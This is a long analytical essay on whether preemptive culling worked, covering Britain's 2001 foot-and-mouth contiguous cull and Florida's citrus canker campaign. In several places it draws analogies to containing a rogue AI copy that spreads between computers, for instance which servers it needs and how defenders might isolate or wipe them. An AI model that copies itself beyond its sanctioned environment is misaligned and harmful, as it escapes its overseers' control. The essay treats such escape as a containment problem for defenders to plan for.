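Even in the second period, slaughter took more than 72 hours on 37% of contiguous farms. Blisters appear two to three days after infection, and animals can shed the virus before that, so some of these herds could have infected others before the slaughter teams arrived. The ministry was short of vets until mid-April, and finding the owners took time. Teams also killed animals faster than they could dispose of them, and in early April more than 200,000 carcasses were awaiting disposal. The ministry denied that the backlog had significantly delayed slaughter, but the National Audit Office found that rotting carcasses had discouraged prompt culling, particularly on contiguous farms.

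Owners' resistance caused further delay. Some refused access to their land, and the ministry occasionally had to seek a High Court injunction. About a fifth of affected farmers in Devon asked for a review of the decision to cull. Opposition was strongest among owners of prime cattle and people who kept a few animals to supplement another income. About one in seven designated contiguous farms had no animals slaughtered. According to Mansley, the ministry did not carry out the contiguous cull at all in north Cumbria, which had about 700 infected farms.

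Local vets' discretion also varied. In Wales, they assessed the risk on each farm from the outset because the Welsh Assembly's rural affairs minister insisted on it. In Dumfries and Galloway, the authorities carried out both culls more fully. In *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks*, Donaldson (2016) recalls opposing the 48-hour cull as a member of the government's science group because it ignored which species a farm kept. Donaldson, who ran the laboratory that tested for the disease, argued in 2001 that vets could watch neighbouring cattle instead of killing them, since cattle show clear signs. The exemption of 26 April was partly in line with this view.

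Tildesley and colleagues found that the culls generally gave priority to the contiguous farms at lowest risk of infection. Infected farms tended to have many cattle, while the preemptive culls fell mainly on sheep and on farms with fewer animals. Resistance by cattle owners and the later exemption for cattle would both have contributed to this pattern, but the data do not show how much. A shutdown of computers could similarly give priority to lower-risk machines if large firms were better than small ones at getting their servers exempted, because large firms' servers are more likely to have the hardware that a rogue AI copy needs.

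### Whether the ministry had the power

The ministry relied on the Animal Health Act 1981, which let the minister order the slaughter of animals that had the disease or were suspected of having it, animals that had been in contact with infected ones, and any others that appeared to the minister to have been "in any way exposed" to the infection. The Act did not mention neighbouring farms, so the contiguous cull was lawful only if animals on those farms counted as exposed. In July 2002 the government told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 2002) that the virus had mainly spread between neighbouring farms, so the department believed that animals next to a confirmed case would have been exposed to it.

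In *The Power to Panic*, Campbell and Lee (2003) argue that most of the slaughter was unlawful because the Act required reasonable suspicion of infection or exposure, and a farm's location inside a circle drawn on a map is not grounds for suspicion. They weaken their case by describing the contiguous cull as the slaughter of everything within three kilometres, which confuses two policies. Their argument is stronger against the 3 km cull than against the contiguous cull, because sharing a boundary with an infected farm is at least some evidence of exposure.

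The courts did not settle whether the cull was lawful. In Scotland, the judge Lord Carloway rejected a challenge by Peter Buckley of Westerhall Farm. In England, the ministry won an injunction in the Winslade case that allowed it to cull cattle on a contiguous farm. A minister told the House of Lords in May 2002 that the courts had tested and upheld the cull (Hansard, 2002), but the Duke of Montrose asked how two judgments based on particular evidence could support a general policy. Campbell and Lee know of 14 further cases that the ministry brought in England and Wales. It withdrew from 11 and lost two of the other three. They also say it dropped at least 200 other proceedings. This record does not suggest that the ministry had much confidence in its legal position, though it may have dropped some cases because the herds had stayed healthy for so long that there was no longer a reason to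 kill them.

The Animal Health Act 2002 removed the need to show that animals had been exposed to infection. It lets the secretary of state order the slaughter of any animals that he or she thinks should be killed to prevent the spread of foot-and-mouth disease. It also strengthened the powers to enforce a cull and reduced owners' opportunities to contest one beforehand. Campbell and Lee read the Act as an admission that the government had lacked the power in 2001. The minister who took it through the Lords said it would clarify and extend the existing powers.

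### What the inquiries criticised

The government appointed Iain Anderson to lead the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry, one of three independent inquiries. Its report, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (2002), accepts that culling apparently healthy animals helped to control the disease, but criticizes how the government adopted the culls. Panic set in during March, decisions became haphazard, and officials changed the culling policy at short notice and often explained it badly. Many farmers and other country people lost trust in the government, although the campaign depended on their cooperation. The science group first met on 26 March, three days after the decision to cull contiguous farms. Donaldson notes that another of the inquiries, by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, objected to relying on models developed during an outbreak.

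The government also considered vaccinating 200,000 cattle in Cumbria before farmers released them onto pasture that might carry the virus, and letting the vaccinated animals live. The science group unanimously supported this milder measure. The government agreed to vaccinate only after the epidemic had passed its peak, and it dropped the plan in the face of opposition from farmers' unions and parts of the food industry.

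### Incentives to report, hide or profit from infection

Farmers had good reason to report the disease, because the law based compensation on an infected animal's value just before it caught the virus. Reports by farmers and their private vets led officials to 72% of the infected farms. Three-quarters of farmers' reports were false alarms, which is probably acceptable when delay does so much harm. Diagnosis still came about two days after the first signs in cattle and five or more days after them in sheep. The National Audit Office attributes this mainly to the difficulty of recognising the disease in sheep, and also to low awareness among farmers and vets, rather than to concealment.

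The penalties for breaking the rules were weak. By the end of July local authorities knew of at least 730 illegal animal movements, had issued 195 cautions and were prosecuting 33 cases. The average fine was £1,000, and a convicted farmer could still claim compensation, which averaged about £125,000 per farmer.

Compensation also created opportunities for profit. Farmers could choose their own valuer, whose fee was 1% of the valuation, up to £1,500 a day. To avoid waiting for valuers, the ministry introduced generous standard rates on 22 March and expected at least 70% of farmers to accept them. Only 4% did, and others treated the rates as a minimum and bargained upwards. The average valuation for cattle rose from about £500 in the first four weeks to about £1,500 in May. Part of this increase was legitimate, since valuers expected a shortage of animals to raise prices.

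The separate scheme for animals stranded by the movement restrictions paid farmers £205 million. In early April, Cabinet Office officials noted that the payments gave farmers a reason to let their animals' welfare deteriorate. Farmers whose healthy animals remained alive under restrictions got nothing, and many of them suffered more financially than those who lost their herds. A scheme that paid computer owners only for machines that defenders wiped would have the same defect, because owners whose machines were only cut off would bear their own losses. Investigators examined 33 reported allegations of fraud or abuse connected with the outbreak, a small number compared with the more than 6,800 farmers who claimed compensation, but unreported cases are not counted. By June 2002, three of the allegations had led to prosecutions.

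### Policy since 2001

In November 2002 the government accepted almost all of Anderson's detailed recommendations, according to Hansard (2002). An interim plan published that March had already provided for a national movement ban as soon as a laboratory confirmed the first case. The plan kept the 24-hour and 48-hour targets but left the culling of contiguous farms to veterinary judgement. When the virus escaped from a laboratory site in Surrey in 2007, it reached only eight farms. In its response to a review of that outbreak, the UK Government noted that Anderson had commended the overall handling. Ministers in England still have the preventive power of 2002, and official plans now treat emergency vaccination as an option from the start of an outbreak.

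Elsewhere in Europe, authorities have combined vaccination with culling. In 2001 the Netherlands could not kill and dispose of animals fast enough to complete a preventive cull within its four-day target. Instead, it vaccinated all the animals around its cluster of infected farms, then slaughtered them as capacity allowed. In 2025 Hungary and Slovakia also vaccinated animals that they intended to slaughter. Defenders of computers could similarly isolate or harden the neighbours of an infected host at once and wipe them later, which would give them time to inspect the machines and spare the clean ones.

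Cypriot authorities finished all outstanding culls on 6 June 2026 and expected vaccines for cattle, sheep and goats the next day, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Θανατώθηκαν 6,5 χιλ. ζώα, ενώ την Κυριακή παραλαμβάνονται εμβόλια κατά αφθώδους*. They had killed about 6,500 animals but spared the fat-tailed sheep in the village of Pachna. On the Greek island of Lesbos, the restrictions also affected people who kept no animals. Euronews' *Foot-and-mouth disease* (2026) reported that visitors and residents could not freely take cheese off the island until August 2026, in the middle of the tourist season.

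## Whether the 2001 cull of healthy herds worked

Culling livestock on farms next to infected ones probably reduced the total number of farms that lost their animals in 2001, but the evidence comes almost entirely from computer models. Several vets who worked on the epidemic think the models were badly wrong and that older methods had already brought the disease under control.

### How the models worked

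Donaldson recalls that four teams of modellers dominated the government's science group, and the team from Imperial College London had the most influence on the cull. In *The foot-and-mouth epidemic in Great Britain* (2001), Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson fitted that team's model to the first two months of the epidemic. They estimated how many farms each infected farm was infecting as controls tightened, allowed for the change in contacts after the movement ban, and simulated further controls. In the version they published in April, they favoured slaughter on infected farms within 24 hours and a cull of livestock within 1.5 kilometres, according to The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease*. By then ministers had acted on earlier results.

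Keeling, Woolhouse and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamics of the 2001 UK foot and mouth epidemic*, followed every farm individually. Tildesley and colleagues later adapted this model to test the culling policies. In it, the rate at which an infectious farm i infects a healthy farm j is the product of three numbers:

rate = susceptibility of j × infectiousness of i × K(distance from i to j).

The first two numbers depend on how many cattle and sheep each farm keeps. For each species, the modellers raise the number of animals to a power and multiply it by a weight for that species, then add the two results. If the power is 0.5, for example, a farm with 400 cattle is twice as susceptible as one with 100, rather than four times as susceptible. K is the dispersal kernel, which Keeling's team estimated from investigators' tracing of infections after the movement ban. Most infections in the model spread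 locally, but a few spread over long distances.

The computer then simulates the epidemic in small time steps. At each step, it adds up the rates from all infectious farms to find each healthy farm's chance of infection, draws random numbers to decide which farms catch the disease, and removes farms as the policy requires. The random draws make every run different, so the modellers run each policy many times and compare the averages.

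This kind of model is better at reproducing regional patterns than what happened to particular farms. Simulations with Keeling's model captured only about 12% of the farms that reported the disease, according to *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity*. This is partly chance, since no model can predict which of several similar farms the virus will reach. The modellers also had no map of farm boundaries, so they approximated each farm's neighbours from its area and the position of its farmhouse. These problems don't rule out using the model to compare national policies, but it would be a poor guide to whether to cull a particular farm's herd.

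### What the simulations found

Tildesley and colleagues simulated the 2001 epidemic under different rules for culling contiguous farms, keeping the other culls and the delays in slaughter unchanged. They judged each rule by how many farms lost livestock, whether infected or not, so a rule that culls many healthy farms does badly unless it also prevents many infections.

| Policy for farms near an infected one | Farms losing livestock (95% interval) | Duration in days |
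|---|---|---|
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 (9,499–16,188) | 346 |
| Cull the lowest-risk neighbours | 11,405 (9,105–13,186) | 234 |
| Cull neighbours at random | 10,413 (8,504–11,796) | 208 |
| Cull the highest-risk neighbours | 9,287 (7,965–10,743) | 191 |
| Cull all neighbours | 9,223 (7,525–11,040) | 195 |
| Cull every farm within 0.8 km | 11,125 (8,620–13,845) | 137 |

The three policies that cull only some neighbours cull the same share of them as the ministry did in 2001. The ministry's choice of farms fell somewhere between picking at random and picking those at lowest risk. On these averages, the contiguous cull saved about 1,700 to 2,700 farms, or 13–21% of those that would have been lost without it. Better choices could have saved another 1,000 to 2,000 farms and ended the epidemic up to a month earlier. The intervals overlap considerably, so by chance an epidemic with the cull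 could have been worse than one without it.

The ring cull used the radius that minimised losses. It ended the epidemic about two months sooner than culling all neighbours did, but about 1,900 more farms lost their livestock. At an average of £125,000 per farm, compensating them would have cost about £240 million. A government that also counted the much larger losses in tourism might reasonably have preferred the ring cull.

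Two universities have claimed larger benefits from the culls. In 2001 the University of Cambridge announced that local culls had reduced the number of farms losing livestock by more than 50%, and the University of Warwick says that more than three times as many farms would have been affected if only infected farms had been culled. Both figures compare the actual policy with one that had no preemptive culling. But vets had long culled dangerous contacts as well as infected farms, and most critics of the contiguous cull support that practice, so the smaller saving of 13–21% is the relevant figure for the dispute.

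### How culling uninfected farms can slow an epidemic

Very few of the farms culled preemptively had the disease. Tildesley and colleagues cite estimates as low as a few per cent. At 3%, the 8,570 preemptive culls would have removed about 260 infected farms, which means officials would have culled more than 30 farms for each infected one. The true share is uncertain because nobody could test every animal before slaughter. Chis Ster and Ferguson (2007), in *Transmission Parameters of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic in Great Britain*, assumed that culled farms without a diagnosis had not been infectious, even if some were infected.

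These numbers would make the cull hard to defend if its only purpose had been to find hidden infection. The modellers reply that removing healthy farms also slows the spread, because it leaves fewer farms for the virus to infect. In their model, the number of new infections that one infected farm causes depends on the sum of its transmission rates to the healthy farms around it. Culling a farm removes one term from that sum, whether or not the culled farm was infected, and also from the sum for any other nearby farm that might become infected later.

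Suppose a valley has 20 farms and an infected farm has an 8% chance of infecting each of the others. The first infected farm will infect 1.52 others on average, so the disease will probably spread. If officials cull the herds on seven uninfected farms, the average falls to 0.96 and the outbreak will die out.

The benefit of culling a farm's animals depends heavily on which farm it is. If a large cattle farm is three times as likely to catch the virus as a small sheep farm, and three times as infectious once infected, culling the cattle farm prevents nine times as much onward spread. Simulated losses were therefore larger when the cull started with the lowest-risk neighbours. The ministry's preemptive culls fell mainly on the smaller sheep farms.

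However, the density argument supports anything that stops a farm from catching the virus, including vaccination. Tildesley and colleagues expect a contiguous cull to increase total losses if vaccination is under way, because many of the farms culled would already be at very low risk. Defenders can likewise make vulnerable computers scarcer near a rogue copy by patching or disconnecting them, without wiping any.

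### Why the cull helped in Cumbria but not in Surrey

When Tildesley and colleagues started simulated epidemics in single counties, the contiguous cull reduced average losses from 9,207 farms to 6,018 in Cumbria and from 1,029 to 469 in Devon, but raised them from 30 to 32 in Surrey. These simulations assumed that slaughter teams always met the 24-hour and 48-hour targets.

Cumbria has many livestock farms close together, so an infected farm is likely to infect others, and preventing one infection can save a long chain of farms. Surrey has far fewer, and an outbreak there would die out after officials culled infected farms and dangerous contacts, so a contiguous cull would prevent little. The cull can also reduce losses in one county and raise them in another with an outbreak of similar size. It reduced losses from 107 farms to 74 in Fife but raised them from 123 to 139 in Gwent, probably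 because of differences in local geography.

Matthews, Haydon and colleagues (2003) analysed this trade-off in *Neighbourhood control policies and the spread of infectious disease*. They found that total losses are lowest at a certain level of neighbourhood culling, that this level rises with R, and that culling too much is safer than culling too little. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that each infected farm would infect R others under the ordinary controls, that officials cull k of its neighbours, and that each of those culls prevents q infections on average. R then falls to R − qk. If the result is below 1, one initial case leads to 1/(1 − R + qk) infected farms in total. Each of them costs 1 + k farms, counting the farm itself and its culled neighbours, so the total loss per initial case is

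L = (1 + k) / (1 − R + qk).

If R is below 1, culling neighbours reduces L only when q exceeds 1 − R. The table shows L when each cull prevents a tenth of the infections a farm would otherwise cause (q = R/10).

| R under ordinary controls | No neighbours culled | Three culled | Six culled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 11.9 | 11.3 |
| 1.2 | No limit | 25.0 | 13.5 |
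| 1.5 | No limit | No limit | 17.5 |

"No limit" means that the epidemic keeps growing until it runs short of farms or the policy changes. If R is 0.5, culling six neighbours per case wastes about seven farms for each initial case. If R is 1.5, culling six ends the epidemic, but culling only three lets it grow. Tildesley and colleagues also conclude from their simulations that culling too little can lose far more farms than culling too much. An unnecessary cull in Surrey lost two extra farms, while failing to cull in Cumbria lost about 3,200.

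This asymmetry is a good reason to cull more when nobody knows R, but it depends on treating all losses as equal. A farm is worth roughly its compensation plus lost income, and losing a few extra farms is tolerable. The calculation would change if one of the neighbours were a hospital's server. It also leaves out the possibility that farmers who expect an unnecessary cull may report disease more slowly, which would raise R.

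The formula also assumes that every cull prevents the same number of infections. In practice, officials can start with the riskiest neighbours, so each further cull achieves less, and the best number usually lies between none and all. The next cull is worthwhile if it prevents more than 1/L infections. If each additional case leads to the loss of 20 farms in total, for example, a cull that prevents one-twentieth of a case saves as many farms as it destroys. For Cumbria, Tildesley and colleagues found that it was best to cull more than five contiguous farms per infected farm if officials culled no dangerous contacts, and about three if they already culled five dangerous contacts.

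The benefit of culling neighbours also depends on the width of the dispersal kernel. If the virus often travels a long way, neighbours account for only a small part of the spread, and culling them prevents little. When Tildesley and colleagues varied the kernel's height and width, culling all neighbours saved up to about 14,000 farms compared with culling only infected farms and dangerous contacts. The savings shrank when the virus was both highly infectious and able to travel far.

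Dybiec, Kleczkowski and Gilligan (2004) found something similar on abstract networks. There was a best radius for the controlled area, and purely local control could contain small to moderately severe outbreaks when only a few links connected distant parts of the network. Computers that share a software flaw would often have more than a few such links.

### The case that the epidemic was already under control

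The critics' simplest argument is about timing. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011) argue in *Destructive tension* that the movement ban and the traditional slaughter policy had brought the spread under control seven days before the contiguous cull began. Confirmed cases lag behind infections, so infections peaked before confirmed cases did. In an earlier paper, Mansley noted that cases levelled off at 40 to 50 a day from 27 March. If incubation took five days, new infections must have stopped rising by about 22 March, and by 17 March in Devon and in Dumfries and Galloway.

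Other evidence supports this. Wilesmith, Stevenson and colleagues found in *Spatio-temporal epidemiology of foot-and-mouth disease in two counties of Great Britain* (2003) that the risk of infection in their Cumbrian study area peaked in the week beginning 8 March. The modellers did not see this at the time. Donaldson recalls that Roy Anderson of Imperial College told the BBC on 21 March that the infection was "not going to peak for many weeks to come".

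The critics are right that a cull that started on 27 March cannot have caused an earlier peak in infections, so Britain did not need the contiguous cull to bring the epidemic into decline. But the cull could still have prevented many cases, because R is close to 1 just after a peak, and small reductions in R can then prevent many infections. If 100 farms are infected, about 900 more infections will follow at an R of 0.9, compared with about 230 at an R of 0.7.

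The exact date is also less certain than the critics suggest. In the Society for Veterinary Epidemiology and Preventive Medicine's *Proceedings of a meeting held at University of Warwick, England* (2003), Honhold, Taylor and colleagues cite an estimate that R in Cumbria did not fall below 1 until the week beginning 28 March. Even that date would be too early for the contiguous cull to have contributed much, since by their account the ministry did not carry it out intensively in Cumbria until 20 April.

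### What the field data show

Honhold and colleagues also looked for a direct effect of the cull in three clusters of infected farms, in Cumbria, the south-west and the area around Settle in Yorkshire. They compared the weekly rate of spread with the speed of slaughter on infected farms and with the number of other farms culled per infected one. In Cumbria and around Settle, the disease spread more slowly when animals were slaughtered sooner after the first blisters appeared. Culling dangerous contacts that were not neighbours had a significant effect in the south-west. Culling contiguous farms had no significant effect in any cluster. *Relationship of speed of slaughter on infected premises and intensity of culking* (Paterson, Mansley and colleagues, 2004) reports the same result.

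This is weak evidence that the contiguous cull did nothing, because the analysis used weekly figures and so had few data points for each cluster. In one comparison, based on seven observations from before 20 April, more contiguous culling did go with slower spread. Honhold's team rejected that result because it implied that a single cull per infected farm would push the rate of spread below zero, which is impossible. They were probably right, but slaughter was getting faster and culls more frequent during those weeks, and so few observations cannot separate the effects of the two. That makes it equally difficult to show that either measure had no effect.

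In the same proceedings, Taylor and colleagues measured how much of the spread was local. They calculated the daily rate of new cases among farms in north Cumbria that had a recently infected farm within 1.5 kilometres, and among those that did not. They estimated that there would have been 48% fewer cases if every farm had faced the lower rate. Mansley concludes that measures limited to neighbouring farms were unlikely to stop the epidemic, since more than half the spread went further. This is true of a contiguous cull used alone, which nobody proposed. If R is 1.5 under the ordinary controls, preventing half of that 48% reduces it to 1.14, and preventing all of it reduces it to 0.78.

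North Cumbria is the closest thing to a comparison region because, by Mansley's account, the ministry did not carry out the contiguous cull there. Half the farms there kept their stock, yet the epidemic rose and fell just as it did in the rest of Britain. If the contiguous cull had been essential, the epidemic should have lasted longer in north Cumbria.

But officials also culled preemptively in north Cumbria. Of the 2,684 farms with susceptible animals in the area that Taylor and colleagues studied, 637 became infected and officials emptied another 706. About a third of the remaining 1,341 had lost their sheep in the 3 km cull. Two epidemic curves can also have the same shape when one involves many more farms than the other. Carlisle's disease control centre, which covered the area, handled 891 of Britain's 2,026 infected farms and had the lowest rate of culling for dangerous contacts and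 contiguous farms. The Cumbrian figures are consistent both with Tildesley and colleagues' view that the severity of the epidemic there shows the effect of too little culling and with the critics' view that the timing of its decline shows the missing culls were unnecessary.

### What the critics say about the models

Donaldson and Paul Kitching, another foot-and-mouth expert on the science group, blamed the Imperial model for the contiguous cull treating all species alike. A pig produces up to 3,000 times as much airborne virus per day as other livestock, according to Mansley, but may need a dose hundreds of times larger than a cow or a sheep does to become infected. A small flock of sheep and a large pig herd therefore pose quite different risks to the farm next door.

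The Imperial team soon accepted that species mattered. Later in 2001, in *Transmission intensity and impact of control policies on the foot and mouth*, Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson found that species, the number of animals and the number of separate pieces of land were central to explaining regional differences. They still supported the cull, and Ferguson said in Scientific American's *Aggressive Culling Could Have Saved More Animals from Foot and Mouth* that their results showed "the need for a rapid and complete contiguous culling policy".

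A second objection, described by Donaldson, is that the Imperial modellers assumed that the virus infected a whole herd at once and that the herd then gave off as much virus as possible until slaughter. Infection actually takes time to spread through a herd, so a newly infected farm gives off less virus than one where most animals are sick. The assumption would make farms look most dangerous in the days before anyone could see symptoms. This exaggerates the benefit of culling neighbouring herds early and understates the benefit of slaughtering infected herds promptly after a report.

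The critics also object to the data. Mansley and colleagues say the modellers relied on data from dissimilar epidemics and on inaccurate livestock figures. Honhold's team adds that the early data may not have shown how quickly slaughter was speeding up, in which case the models would have underestimated how well the ordinary controls were working. *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) describes the models as unvalidated. Ministers adopted a policy affecting thousands of farms before anyone had checked whether the models could predict an epidemic they had not been fitted to.

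Later work answers some of these objections. Tildesley and colleagues used a model that distinguishes cattle from sheep and takes its parameters from the 2001 epidemic, but its dispersal kernel is still open to question. Taylor and colleagues report that investigators could not be certain of the source of most infections. Investigators generally assumed that a nearby farm was responsible if a new case was within three kilometres of an earlier one and they found no link to a more distant source. A kernel estimated from such records may exaggerate local spread and therefore the benefit of culling neighbouring herds.

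### Whether vets could have done better

Donaldson objects on practical grounds that the contiguous cull took vets and support staff away from more urgent work. The main simulations leave this out, because they keep slaughter times the same with and without the contiguous cull. Dropping the cull might have let teams reach infected farms faster. But Tildesley and colleagues also simulated an epidemic in which teams always met the 24-hour and 48-hour targets and culled no farms just for being contiguous. On average, 11,894 farms were lost, compared with 10,413 for a random contiguous cull with the actual delays. In the model, even meeting every target did not make up for dropping the contiguous cull. The field data suggest instead that speed mattered more, since they show an effect of speed but none of contiguous culling. Better evidence on how much transmission happens before anyone notices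 symptoms would help to resolve this disagreement, because prompt slaughter achieves less if most transmission happens that early.

Vets could also judge each neighbouring farm separately, as they did in Cumbria from May to September 2001. *Evaluation of the application of veterinary judgement in the pre-emptive cull* (Wingfield, Wroth and colleagues, 2004) reports that they ordered fewer culls than an automatic policy would have required and limited some of them to part of the farm. They still removed the groups of animals at risk of direct transmission, and they did not leave behind infected animals that might have spread the disease.

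This is the best evidence against an automatic cull, though it comes from a period when Britain had more vets and far fewer cases. In late March, when inspections had already stopped in Cumbria for lack of staff, the ministry could not have assessed every neighbouring farm within two days. Defenders of computers may do better if they can inspect many machines automatically, but if each inspection takes an expert several hours, they will have the same problem the ministry had in March.

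### What remains unknown

Some of the dispute is settled. The contiguous cull did not start the epidemic's decline, nearly all the farms it emptied were free of infection, and the first models were crude in ways that probably favoured culling. It is also hard to deny that emptying farms slows local spread where livestock are dense, since by the critics' own figures about half the cases in north Cumbria came from a nearby infected farm. The remaining dispute is whether the cull prevented more losses than it caused.

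The case for the 3 km sheep cull is weaker. Blood tests during and after the epidemic found antibodies in very few flocks. Mansley and colleagues suggest that the disease may die out by itself among sheep kept at low density.

Every comparable region had preemptive culling, and officials did not randomly assign farms to different policies the way researchers in Guinea did with Ebola contacts. Estimates of how the epidemic would have gone without the cull therefore come only from simulations. In a follow-up to its 2002 inquiry, the Royal Society said that research on whether outbreaks require any culling beyond infected farms and dangerous contacts was still unfinished.

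Wingfield and colleagues estimate that a contiguous farm had a 5% risk of infection by direct transmission and a 12% risk by indirect transmission. If culling such a farm prevented all of that risk, q in the formula above would be 0.17, and the cull would reduce total losses whenever R under the other controls was above 0.83. If half the culls came too late to help, R would have to be above about 0.92. Whether culling reduced losses in a given area could therefore have depended on whether R there was 0.8 or 0.95 in April. Estimating R that precisely would have required complete local records of each case, and in the first weeks the ministry had neither the records nor the staff to enter and analyse them.

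## Culls that fell short in Florida citrus and English badgers

Experts still disagree about whether Britain's contiguous cull of 2001 saved more farms than it sacrificed, but Florida's campaign against citrus canker plainly failed. The authorities destroyed more than 16 million trees over ten years, then gave up in January 2006 because the disease had spread too widely. In England, culling badgers near infected cattle herds seems to have made cattle tuberculosis more common. The two campaigns probably failed for different reasons. Canker kept spreading far beyond the area that crews had cleared, while badgers that survived a cull may have roamed more widely and carried the infection with them. A rogue AI copy could both jump to computers far outside the cleared area and spread more widely after surviving a cull.

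### How Florida chose its radius

Citrus canker is a bacterial disease that scars fruit and makes leaves and fruit drop early. The bacteria ooze from wet leaves and travel in wind-driven rain. In 1995, inspectors found canker near Miami's airport, in about 14 square miles of mostly residential land. Crews began cutting down or cutting back infected trees and all other citrus within 125 feet (38 metres) of them. This radius came from Argentina, where researchers had detected the bacteria up to 32 metres from infected trees, according to *Citrus canker* (Gottwald, Graham and Schubert, 2002).

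The radius was much too small for Miami. In January 1996 a storm with tornadoes crossed the infected area, and by midsummer canker had spread six to seven miles to the north-east. The Argentine researchers had worked in orchards with different weather, before the arrival of the Asian leafminer, an insect whose tunnels wound leaves and make infection much easier. Florida stopped cutting healthy trees in March 1998, partly because homeowners had sued. Government and university scientists then set out to measure how far the disease was spreading.

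Researchers mapped 18,769 backyard trees in five parts of Miami. They estimated when each diseased tree had caught canker, using signs such as the age of its lesions, and grouped the infections into 30-day periods. They then measured the distance from each newly infected tree to the nearest tree that already had the disease. The longest distance in each area and period ranged from 12 to 3,474 metres. *Geo-referenced spatiotemporal analysis of the urban citrus canker epidemic in Florida* (2002) describes these figures as probable underestimates, because the true source may have been further away than the nearest diseased tree. The figures could also be too high if the true source was a closer infected tree just outside the mapped area.

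A group of scientists, regulators and growers looked at the early results and chose a radius of 1,900 feet (579 metres). Gottwald and his co-authors say this radius takes in the majority of the new infections that a diseased tree causes within 30 days. The Florida Senate's *Interim Mandatory Review, Citrus Canker Exposed Trees* (2004) makes the stronger claim that all the bacteria fall within that distance 95% of the time. A majority could be much less than 95%, so lawmakers may have expected more from the rule than the scientists did. The state adopted the new radius in early 2000, and the legislature wrote it into law in 2002.

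The new circle, with a radius of 1,900 feet, had 231 times the area of the old one, with a radius of 125 feet. Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Strategies for the Eradication of Asiatic Citrus Canker*, put the density of citrus in built-up south-east Florida at about one tree per 1,000 square metres. At that density, the old circle would contain about five trees and the new one about 1,050.

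### Why a wider ring still missed the jumps

How much a wider ring helps depends on the tail of the dispersal kernel, meaning how quickly the chance of infection falls at long distances. Cunniffe, Stutt and colleagues (2015), in *Optimising and Communicating Options for the Control of Invasive Plant Disease*, simulated canker with two kernels:

thin tail: K(d) ∝ exp(−d/α)

thick tail: K(d) ∝ 1 / (1 + (d/α)²)

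Here d is the distance from the infected tree and α, set at 20 metres, is the scale of the spread. With the thin tail, the chance of infection falls by the same proportion with every extra metre. With the thick tail, the chance at long distances falls only with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter.

The table applies these two kernels to a landscape with one tree per 1,000 square metres, out to ten kilometres in every direction. It shows the share of new infections that would fall inside rings of different sizes.

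| Radius | Trees inside | Infections inside, thin tail | Infections inside, thick tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 m (125 feet) | 5 | 57% | 12% |
| 200 m | 126 | Over 99.9% | 37% |
| 579 m (1,900 feet) | 1,050 | Almost 100% | 54% |
| 3,474 m | 37,900 | Almost 100% | 83% |

With the thin tail, a 200-metre ring catches nearly all the infections, and a wider one destroys more trees for little benefit. No ring works well with the thick tail, because each doubling of the radius catches roughly the same number of additional infections but takes in four times as many trees. A ring wide enough to cover the longest distance measured in Miami would contain 37,900 trees and still miss a sixth of the infections.

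It is unclear which kernel is more accurate. The thin tail fits the Miami data slightly better, but Cunniffe and colleagues point out that infection was also entering the study areas from outside, which makes a thick tail hard to detect. *Post-hurricane Analysis of Citrus Canker II* (Gottwald and Irey, 2007) used an inverse power law, which has a thick tail, for the spread caused by Hurricane Wilma in 2005. The thick-tailed column is therefore probably too pessimistic for ordinary rain and more realistic for a hurricane season.

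The simulations placed 2,000 trees on four square kilometres, and whether culling could reliably limit losses depended on the tail. With the thin tail, the best culling radius was 159 metres and the median loss was 132 trees. Any radius between 122 and 329 metres kept the risk of losing more than a fifth of the trees below 10%. With the thick tail, no radius kept the risk that low, even when the researchers cut the infection rate to a third of its earlier value.

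Even a ring that catches 95% of infections can fail, because each infection outside it starts a new cluster where nobody is looking. Suppose a cluster causes 40 infections before crews clear it. If 5% of them land outside the ring, the cluster starts two new ones, and the number of clusters doubles each time. The number shrinks only if crews clear the average cluster before it has caused 20 infections. Florida was too slow to do this. The disease was easiest to see about 107 days after a storm, and according to Parnell and colleagues, another 60 to 120 days usually passed between detection and removal.

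Finding clusters sooner would probably have helped more than widening the ring again. In simulations by Cunniffe and colleagues, surveying less often or waiting longer before removal did more damage than a moderate fall in inspectors' ability to spot a diseased tree. The amount of disease already present when control began mattered even more. If 2.5% of the trees, scattered at random, had the disease at that point, eradication meant losing about 80% of all the trees even with the best radius.

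People also carried the disease to places that no ring would have covered. In 2004, inspectors found canker on Pine Island, off the Gulf coast. They traced one group of cases to a possible source, a lime tree that someone had brought from the far south of the state about eight years earlier.

Ring culling did work on small, isolated outbreaks. In Sun City Center, near Tampa, inspectors found 57 infected trees in late 1999. Crews destroyed 2,045 backyard trees, and authorities lifted the quarantine in February 2002. Inspectors found canker in the town again in December 2004, after that year's hurricanes.

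### Lawsuits, hurricanes and the bill

The campaign destroyed 16,508,095 trees, according to the Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services' *Comprehensive Report on Citrus Canker in Florida* (2012). Commercial groves lost 11.3 million, nurseries 4.3 million and homeowners 850,643. The county figures show that 620,377 of the homeowners' trees, or 73%, had no known infection. In Orange County, which includes Orlando, crews removed 51 such trees for each infected one. In Miami-Dade they removed 1.6, probably because the disease was so common there that most rings overlapped and contained many infected trees.

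Many homeowners objected to losing healthy trees to protect an industry they had no part in. In simulations, Parnell and colleagues found that homeowners' and growers' interests conflicted when backyard trees and groves were in separate areas at low density, as along much of Florida's coast. A wider culling radius there saved commercial trees but lost more residential ones. When the two were mixed together, nearly the same radius was best for both. Owners of home computers and small servers could be in the same position as the homeowners if defenders shut down their machines mainly to protect large data centres.

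From November 2000, lawsuits restricted the cutting of healthy trees in south Florida. One injunction required a diagnosis of every tree. Courts upheld the 1,900-foot rule in January 2003, but cutting stopped again that August while an appeal was pending. The Florida Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2004. For most of those 39 months, crews in the worst-hit region could not carry out the policy the scientists had designed, which makes it hard to say how the radius would have performed if crews had applied it promptly.

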